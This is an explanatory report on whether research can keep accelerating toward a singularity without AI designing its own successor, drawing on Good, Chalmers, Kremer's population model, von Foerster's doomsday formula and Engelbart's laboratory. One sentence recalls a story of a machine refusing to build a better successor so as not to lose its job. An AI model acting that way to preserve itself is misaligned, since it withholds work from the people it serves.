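# Can research accelerate towards a singularity without AI designing its own successor?

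## Good's argument and the question of who does the designing

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design better machines, which design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the best-known version of the idea in 1965. Many later writers call it "the singularity", though that word has several meanings, some of which don't involve intelligent machines.

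Good's explosion begins when a machine takes over the design of its own successor. But research can also speed up while people stay in charge of it. Scientists build better instruments, computers and software, then use them to do more science, including the science behind the next instruments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives computer chips as an example, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. These feedback loops don't require a machine to design anything by itself. It is much less clear whether such a loop can keep accelerating, as Good expected his to, or whether it speeds research up at first and then levels off.

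The question is now practical because artificial intelligence (AI) helps with AI research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" whether AI does a little of the work or all of it, while other authors keep the term for fully automated work. This report uses two narrower terms to avoid confusion. In successor design, an AI system designs the next AI system, with no further need for people. In assisted research, people choose the questions and judge the results, and AI does part of the work in between.

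### Good's argument, step by step

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), spent most of his pages on how a brain might store meaning. The argument for an explosion takes up a few lines near the start. It goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
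3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Good's argument depends heavily on the machine doing the designing. A better machine is then also a better designer, so each success makes the next one easier. If a person does the designing instead, a better machine can save them time or show them something new, but the next improvement still depends on someone who is no cleverer than before.

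If Good's argument works, ultraintelligent machines would be sufficient to bring about an intelligence explosion. The argument does not rule out other routes to the same acceleration, and Good did not claim that it did.

Good also recognised that a machine that could design a better machine might not do so. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He left open whether one better machine would lead to an endless series of them. As Ord points out, the repetition is only implicit in Good's text.

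Good had made a similar argument years earlier in a lecture at IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). There he required only a machine that was "good enough", which he thought might cost $100 million. People would have it design an even better machine, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, there would be hardly any period of assisted research, because the world would go through only a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good wanted to lengthen this transition to give people a chance to adapt, and he thought that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers would help.

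### What Good expected of people working with machines

Good wrote more about the in-between period in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he observed that better computers and programming techniques were already speeding up work on AI. Programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger and more intuitive units, and could change a program in minutes instead of weeks. He expected the work to "expand exponentially" for about eight years and could not tell where it would saturate. Good did not call this feedback loop an explosion, and it included people, since programmers used the improving tools to make further progress.

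He saved that word for a later stage, when people would teach a machine how it was built and then set it to work on a larger and far more economical successor. Medicine and other urgent fields would then advance rapidly from month to month, and human scientists might no longer play a central part.

In the same essay, Good considered what would happen if machines never got that far. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it did, people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking up information and for other work that needs a huge memory and only modest intelligence. He thought such machines would almost certainly transform scientific research, but he looked to "specially bred men and women" for an intelligence explosion in that case. He also suggested that the ceiling might last only until these artificially bred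 geniuses worked on the problem.

Good came close to asking whether excellent tools in ordinary human hands could produce an explosion, and he seems to have thought not. In both of his scenarios the explosion comes from better minds, whether people build them or breed them. He gave no argument for this view, and his own definition makes it a little puzzling. In a note to the essay, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition concerns only speed, so it would apply if tools made all of science ten times faster, even if science then stayed at that pace for good. Tools that "transform" research might well speed it up that much.

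Good was more positive about the partnership in the 1965 paper. He wrote that until someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, perhaps the best intellectual feats will come from people and machines working in a very close relationship, which others called "symbiotic" and he preferred to call "biomechanical". The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had told him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". Good thought that in chess the machine has the advantage in speed and accuracy, and the person in imagination. He thought this division could change, because much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master, and machines can take over routine work.

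Good also expected the partnership to help build better machines by attracting money. He thought the joint feats of people and machines by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development, so assisted research would come first and fund the work on an ultraintelligent machine.

The best-known account of the partnership is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, in which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people should set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for an insight. When he tracked his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours making six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

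Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one person, but it is useful for a rough calculation. If a computer did all of that 85 percent instantly, the remaining 15 percent would still take as long as before. Licklider would get through his work about 6.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.15), and no further improvement in the computer would raise that figure. The remaining work is a bottleneck task, meaning that research requires it and tools do not speed it up. The calculation probably underestimates the computer's benefit, because Licklider also found that he chose problems, to an embarrassing extent, by whether the clerical work was feasible, and with better tools he would have tried different ones. Still, he did not promise endless acceleration. He expected machines to outdo people at most kinds of thinking eventually, after an interim of "10 or 500" years that should be the most creative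 in human history.

### What the argument needs in order to work

Good's few lines leave much unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the missing parts in *The Singularity*. In his version, people first build AI about as intelligent as a person. An improved AI, more intelligent than any person, follows soon after. A chain of designs then leads to superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

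Chalmers's argument for AI beyond the human level requires the original AI to come from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction regularly produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce greater intelligence. Copying a brain in software has a similar problem, since a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original. A learning algorithm is more promising, because its makers can improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers's case for this stage rests on how computer products are ordinarily soon replaced by better ones, and so far people have made those improvements.

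The machine has to become the designer only in the last stage. For that stage, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, each generation can be more intelligent than the last without the total increase ever becoming large. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these increases never exceed a total of about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

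Chalmers thinks the thesis has some plausibility. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This seems like weak evidence, because Turing worked in a field where almost everything was still undiscovered, and we can learn little from his example about whether the hundredth improvement comes as easily as the first. Chalmers himself considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle built into the process. But he thinks the most likely thing to prevent an explosion is that people or machines will choose not to go ahead.

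Two of his refinements matter a great deal for assisted research. One is that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It requires only a "self-amplifying" ability, meaning one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be enough. The machine therefore need not surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition required. But other abilities improve only as far as they correlate with the self-amplifying one, so runaway growth in programming ability might do little for medicine, for example.

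The other refinement concerns enhanced people. Chalmers allows that an explosion might start from human brains improved by drugs, genetics or implants, or just aided by increasingly sophisticated tools. An enhanced person might find further enhancements that nobody else could. He expects this to be a first stage at best, since biological brains are slow and their architecture may also limit them. But he also stipulates that people whose minds extend into technology count as artificial. By that definition, a scientist with sufficiently powerful software already is the superhuman AI, so part of the dispute about who does the designing is only about words. It is more useful to ask which steps of the work still have to wait for a person.

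Waiting matters most in what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, which he distinguishes from an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the designers are human engineers, a chip that is twice as fast halves the time they spend waiting for a simulation but doesn't make them think any faster.

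### "Singularity" with and without superhuman minds

The word "singularity" predates Good's paper, and at first it had nothing to do with machines designing machines. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is about technology in general and does not specify who or what produces it.

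The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that this missed the point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress", whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In that case, he suggested, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He gave no evidence for this scenario, but it includes a definite claim about where human designers get stuck, which we can test against the history of chip design. Vinge also thought that superhuman intelligence could come from people working very closely with computers, not only from a machine.

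Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity". It distinguishes "self improving technology", in which better technology allows faster development of still better technology, from "intelligence explosion", in which smarter systems improve themselves. Good's argument is about intelligence explosions. Assisted research is a form of self-improving technology, and the open question is whether self-improving technology can accelerate towards a singularity on its own.

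### Growth rates that fall, hold steady or rise

"Run away" needs a more exact meaning, and a single equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology, or of whatever ability the research improves, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level of A affects further progress. Ord discusses this equation for AI, and Sandberg discusses it for knowledge in general, using different letters.

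Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is kA^(r−1). If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, the growth rate is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is called superexponential growth.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at first at a rate of 10 percent a year, so that k is 0.1:

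| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth rate when A reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 3.5% a year |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 10% a year |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 80% a year |

With r at 2, the formula reaches infinity in year 10, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to follow the formula to infinity. Something the formula leaves out has to take over before year 10, so the formula must fail by then, but it may still describe events well for a long stretch before it fails.

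Growth can also be superexponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, then 30 percent, and so on. He thinks this kind of explosion is likelier because of the "generation time", the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. If the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot reach infinity, no matter how much each trip around the loop adds. Research that waits for people to choose questions and judge results surely has such a minimum. A literal singularity therefore seems out of reach for assisted research, but its growth rate could still keep rising for long enough to matter.

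This is easy to confuse with a simpler, one-time speed-up. Suppose that research would have followed some curve A(t), and that AI makes it follow A(10t) instead. A decade of progress now arrives every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerously fast on its own. But the curve keeps its shape, and in the equation only k changes, from 0.1 to 1. If r is 0.5, the first doubling takes ten months instead of more than eight years, but each later doubling still takes longer than the one before it.

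Acceleration continues as long as the growth rate keeps rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in its definition of a software-driven explosion, which requires each percentage gain in technology to keep raising the growth rate by some minimum proportion. The definition excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate and a high growth rate that levels off. In the equation above, this requirement means that r must be greater than 1.

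A series of one-time speed-ups can add up to continuing acceleration, at least for a while. If a new tool raises k, and the faster research produces another tool that raises k again, the growth rate keeps rising until the tools stop coming or their effects shrink. This makes it hard to tell which kind of growth is under way while it is happening. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation.

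The main force working against acceleration is diminishing returns to research: each advance takes more work than the one before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more labour over time. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Adding researchers helps less than one would hope, because they duplicate each other's work and some of the most valuable work is hard to divide.

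Ord sets out a version of this that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays the same, the exponent on A is below 1 and growth slows, as in the top row of the table. To keep the growth rate up, research labour has to keep increasing.

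A feedback loop could do that. If L rises in proportion to A, the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. In the recent models that Ord describes, this happens because AI can do research as well as a person can, so more efficient AI means more researchers. Successor design is therefore an assumption of these models, but the algebra does not require it. Tools that multiplied the work of a fixed group of people in proportion to A would produce the same equation.

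Tools may not be able to keep raising researcher uplift, the factor by which AI increases the work a researcher gets done in a given time. If people keep even a small share of the tasks, and those tasks do not speed up, uplift reaches a limit like Licklider's 6.7 and the growth rate stops rising. If that share keeps shrinking, or if tools also speed up the tasks people keep, the limit rises. Economists' models with several inputs differ mainly over how far it can rise.

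Five questions help to show how close any real case of faster research comes to the explosion that Good had in mind:

1. What multiplied research? It might have been more people, more money, better tools or machine labour.
2. What fed back into it? A tool that speeds up research gives it one push, and there is a loop only if the faster research leads to the next tool.
3. Who designed the next tool? People may have done it alone or with a machine's help, or a machine may have done it without them.
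4. Did the growth rate keep rising, or did research move to a higher pace and stay there?
5. What stopped the acceleration, or could stop it? The candidates include diminishing returns, bottleneck tasks, a minimum time for each trip around the loop, and a decision by the people involved to hold back.

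## World population growth: acceleration without machines

Research was speeding up for thousands of years before anyone built a computer. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Kremer (1993) traced the acceleration to a feedback loop that doesn't require people to become cleverer. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

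### The loop, step by step

The simplest version of the model starts with farming. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person working the same land adds less food than the one before. Income per person therefore falls as population rises, unless technology improves.

Kremer then assumes, like Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore raises income only until population growth brings it back down. The population that technology A can support is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share of output, 1−α, is about a third, this is A cubed, so doubling A supports eight times as many people. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this assumption across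 countries and found that before 1500 better technology went with denser populations but not with noticeably richer ones.

The last step is research. In the model, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention also costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. If g is research productivity per person, the three steps combine like this:

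1. Technology grows at the rate gP.
2. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
3. So population grows at the rate cP, where c is g/(1−α).
4. Multiplying that rate by P gives the number of people added each year: dP/dt = cP².

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous section, with people in place of technology and r equal to 2. If population starts at P₀, the solution is:

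P(t) = 1 / (1/P₀ − ct)

The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(cP₀), the finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before that date.

Diminishing returns to research do not necessarily break this loop. Kremer also tried an equation in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population then rises with P^(2/3) instead of P. Growth is slower but still superexponential, because the number of inventors rises fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

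### A million years of population estimates

Kremer assembled estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Growth averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was 2.02 percent.

Across 37 periods, the annual population growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as expected if the growth rate is proportional to population, and excluding the data from before 200 BC hardly changed the result. With the 1960 population of 3.02 billion as the starting point, this coefficient implies a singularity 63 years later, in 2023.

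This correlation doesn't prove that people caused the acceleration, because technology could have sped up its own growth, with population following. Kremer calculated that the exponent on A would then have to be about 4 to match the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing like that happened. The exponent could have been 4 for most of history and then dropped below 1, but Kremer found this less plausible than a model in which research needs people. This weakens the case that tools will accelerate research by themselves, since that would require technology to speed up its own growth.

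### Regions that the rising seas cut off

If more people produce more ideas, large isolated populations should develop technology faster than small ones. The end of the last ice age provided a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world, leaving them with almost no contact until about 1500. Kremer assumed that the regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, so the larger ones had more potential inventors.

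| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farming, cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

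That figure makes the test look stronger than it is. The test compares only five regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the sizes of the differences less well than their order. For the model to produce the Old World's density in 1500, c has to be more than six times the value from the world population data. Even then, the predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer suggested that historians may have underestimated the population of 10,000 BC, and that Africa south of the Sahara may belong in a separate group.

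Another objection is that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. But countries borrow ideas. Belgium, in Kremer's example, had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because it could use what the rest of the world had invented. For most technologies, the relevant population is everyone an idea can reach, even if it takes centuries to spread.

### The formula for 13 November 2026

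The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had found the same pattern in 1960 without an economic model. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or about mid-November 2026. The paper's title is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

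At the start of 1960, τ was 66.87, which is about 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion. The same calculation gives the other figures below. The recorded populations up to 1990 are Kremer's, and the later two come from DeLong's *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (1998) and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

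| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | about 6 |
| 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

The doomsday formula held up well for thirty years, and in 1990 its prediction was still slightly too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. After 1990, actual population fell behind the formula. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

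Human biology alone would have prevented that. Doubling in five years takes growth of about 15 percent a year, far more than any possible birth rate. Ord's generation time is here a human generation, because a child has to grow up before it can invent anything or have children.

Von Foerster knew that the curve would fail. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek way of showing that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian MacEachern similarly reads it as an argument for deliberately lowering the birth rate. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula, but a little unfair to von Foerster, who on either reading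 wanted people to limit population growth.

### Why the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model explains how the acceleration could end without famine or overcrowding. In the simple version, population jumps immediately to the level technology can support, but real populations take time to grow. While technology improved slowly, population could keep up and income per person stayed low. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, people became richer and stayed richer.

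At first this made population grow even faster, largely because fewer people died. But as incomes kept rising, people had fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons: higher wages make time spent on children more costly, education raises that cost further, and the value of women's time rises relative to men's. Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. In the model, the loop causes this transition by itself, because faster research raises incomes and people have fewer children once they are rich.

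The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out. It fell from 2.02 percent a year in that decade to 1.81 percent in the 1980s, and the figures in the table imply an average of about 1.2 percent between 1998 and 2026. Shendruk reports that today's birth rate is roughly half that of 1960. Nater (2026) reports in *Experts* that two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to replace the parents.

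One of von Foerster's readers anticipated this. In a November 1960 letter that MacEachern found in the archives, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote that overpopulation would soon stop being a problem if women could have only the children they wanted.

The step from output back to researchers failed in the 1960s. People still had new ideas and the world kept getting richer, but the extra wealth no longer led to proportionately more people.

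### One accelerating curve or several steady ones?

Economic output might have kept accelerating even though population did not. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a superexponential curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. This curve also reached infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that another explosion is possible if old patterns return.

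This does not independently confirm the population loop, because nobody measured world output in 5000 BC and estimates of early output rest partly on the same guesses about population. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, and one of his two methods for estimating income before 1820 infers it from population growth. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) also traces much of the economist Angus Maddison's early data to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas is Kremer's main source.

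Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates should hide the pattern rather than create it. If historians set the population of some year too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with fast growth, which is the opposite of what the model implies. A bias shared across the estimates would be more worrying, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured history as bursts of growth followed by plateaus, not as a smooth acceleration. The ancient numbers may be badly wrong in detail, but it is hard to see how growth then could have been more than a tiny fraction of what it later became.

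The economist Robin Hanson accepts that growth sped up but argues that it did so in two large jumps rather than continuously. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the history of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, built on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. On this reading, the next speed-up, if there is one, need not come from having more people.

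Kremer objected that theories with sharp breaks rarely explain when a break should come, and that they treat most of history as stagnation even though people invented the wheel, the plough and the compass in that time. The statistics are less decisive. A test on all the population data finds no break at the industrial revolution in 1800, but it can find one if the data stop at 1960. With so few reliable data points before 1500, it is difficult to tell a smooth curve from a series of jumps. The smooth curve has a mechanism behind it, which is some reason to favour it, and the evidence from the isolated regions supports that mechanism whatever the exact shape of the curve.

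### When the number of people is nearly fixed

If Kremer is even roughly right, growth can keep accelerating without AI that designs its successor, or any AI at all, but research has to produce more researchers. People invented every tool in this loop, and the growth rate still rose for thousands of years, with interruptions for plagues and wars.

The population evidence provides much less support for the idea that better tools alone are enough to sustain acceleration. By combining the long population record with modern growth rates, Kremer estimated that the exponent on technology in the research equation is about 0.4 when population stays fixed. This estimate already includes whatever help researchers got from better instruments and methods. Since 0.4 is below 1, a fixed number of people with ever better tools would keep making progress, but at a declining percentage rate.

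Something else would have to increase the number of researchers. Countries can move more of their people into research and train them better, but the share who do research cannot pass 100 percent. *1960* (Alexander 2019) suggests that AI could turn money into researchers, as farming once turned food into researchers.

The same estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much tools would have to multiply the work of a fixed population for the growth rate to keep rising. Kremer put the exponent on the number of researchers at about 1.2. Each doubling of technology would therefore have to increase the effective number of researchers by more than about 41 percent, beyond the help that tools have given in the past. The old loop far exceeded that threshold, since a doubling of technology eventually supported eight times as many people. A tool that made every researcher 41 percent more productive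 once would not be enough, because the gain would have to recur with each further doubling.

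## Engelbart's laboratory: people improving their own tools

A fixed number of people can keep research accelerating only if their tools keep helping them make better tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a laboratory that would deliberately use its own tools to build better ones. He ran one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California from 1963 to 1977, where his team invented the computer mouse.

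### The bootstrapping plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) observed that people rely on physical tools, language, methods of working, and training in all three to solve hard problems. He treated a person and these aids as a single system, which he wanted to redesign around the computer. He called this "intelligence amplification", a term he traced to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. The whole system would show more intelligence than the person could alone, even though the person would be no cleverer than before.

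One of Engelbart's examples was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that could copy any passage from an old draft. It would save retyping, but he cared more about the new ways of working it would allow. A writer who could rearrange a draft quickly could set down thoughts in any order, follow more complicated trains of thought, and keep files that would otherwise be too much trouble. Each new habit might make another one practical. He saw no reason not to expect a total gain in intellectual effectiveness comparable to the gain in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. Much of the later argument about his work depends on his claim that intelligence is probably not what limits people's intellectual work today.

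His plan for the laboratory went like this:

1. Four to six people build simple tools for writing and changing computer programs.
2. They use these tools in their own research, which involves a lot of programming.
3. The tools make them more effective, so they build better tools and adopt those too.

Engelbart chose programming partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and partly because the researchers could use the results in their own work. He wrote that this could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely", though he did not estimate how much each round would add to the next. After the first phase, one group would go on improving the researchers' own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while another turned the results into practical systems for everyone else.

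Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with specially trained subjects. By 1962 he preferred to build quickly and roughly, because he thought everyone would be able to tell if the team was making progress. This was a sensible way to start, but it makes the laboratory hard to judge as an experiment, because people can easily notice that they work faster than they used to but have much more trouble noticing whether they are still speeding up.

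### What the laboratory built

Engelbart struggled to find funding at first. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1986), he recalled that one agency turned him down because Palo Alto was so far from the centres of computer expertise. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began supporting the work in 1963, when Licklider had just taken charge of computing there. NASA and the Air Force contributed later. In 1964 the team had one display workstation, which probably cost more than $100,000.

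The team developed the mouse in 1965, while looking for the best way to point at things on a screen. By 1966 the team was writing, maintaining and documenting all its programs inside its own system, NLS. From then on, an improvement to NLS also improved the tool the team used to make the next one.

In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS in a now-famous 90-minute presentation at a computer conference in San Francisco. The computer was about 30 miles away at SRI, and two leased video links carried the pictures. He and his colleagues edited text and graphics on screen, retrieved documents, and showed how the laboratory used the system for its own planning and programming. Engelbart later called the event a considerable gamble and "possibly an outright misuse of research funding".

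Two years later the team had to move NLS to a different kind of computer. The programmers wrote the new code in NLS on the old machine, then sent it over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to a machine in Utah for testing. Engelbart thought the move was remarkably quick, and credited this partly to the network and partly to NLS. This is probably the clearest case of the laboratory's tools helping to build their own replacements, though the account rests on his memory and he gave no figures.

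The laboratory grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976. But from 1974 its sponsors increasingly funded applications that other organisations wanted, and work on Engelbart's own plan "virtually stopped". That year the team deliberately made its own tools worse by giving up its fast local displays, so that it would have to use the same remote service as its customers. SRI transferred the system to Tymshare, a commercial computing firm, in 1977. Engelbart called this period the "great collapse" and thought much of the trouble came from how differently everyone involved pictured the future of the work.

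### UberTool

In 2008 the laboratory became a test case in a debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that an AI might improve itself very suddenly. Their blog posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for this sudden improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another in a loop, with tool A improving B, B improving C, and C improving A. UberTool keeps the best versions to itself and repeats the loop as fast as it can. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially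 changed the growth rate of the world economy.

He then named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart had never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had understood very early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another. He also knew a lot about what those tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. His laboratory therefore looked like the most likely place for UberTool to work.

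In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson observed that Engelbart's tools did not seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. Engelbart had the key insights, but the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should expect to do better.

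Hanson also wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, which would make the test look shorter than it was. By Engelbart's own account, significant support lasted until 1977. The team was using NLS for all its programming by 1966 and could follow its own plan until about 1974, so the loop had roughly eight years to take off.

### "Insufficiently recursive"

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had never properly closed. If Engelbart expected a computer to make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's mental effort goes into using the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. The computer makes it easier to cut and paste, but the writer still has to think of good sentences and good arguments, and nobody knows how to speed that up with a better screen. Inventing new tools is the same kind of work, and Yudkowsky pictured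 the hard part as thinking done away from the computer, such as in the shower.

Hanson objected that modern office workers are surely more than 10 percent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky granted that computers make people far more productive at some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but he was concerned only with gains that people can reinvest by making tools that help them make still better tools. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

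None of these percentages is a measurement. Yudkowsky also admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper, and he may have been a little unfair to it. Engelbart claimed that making text easier to rearrange would lead people to think in new ways that would help them invent, not that typing was most of the work.

The laboratory's history counts against Engelbart here, since a team with some of the best tools in the world did not visibly progress faster than everyone else. Both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's explanations fit this result. Perhaps the tools barely helped with the inventive part of the work, as Yudkowsky's explanation suggests, or perhaps 45 people were too few to supply thousands of small insights, as Hanson's does. An AI that could do the inventing would remove Yudkowsky's obstacle, but a small group of such AIs might still supply too few insights.

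### The arithmetic of reinvested gains

Yudkowsky took his way of thinking about loops from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another atom. A chain reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the first working reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the factor was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. At 0.9994, one splitting atom would have led to a total of about 1,700 splits before the reaction died out.

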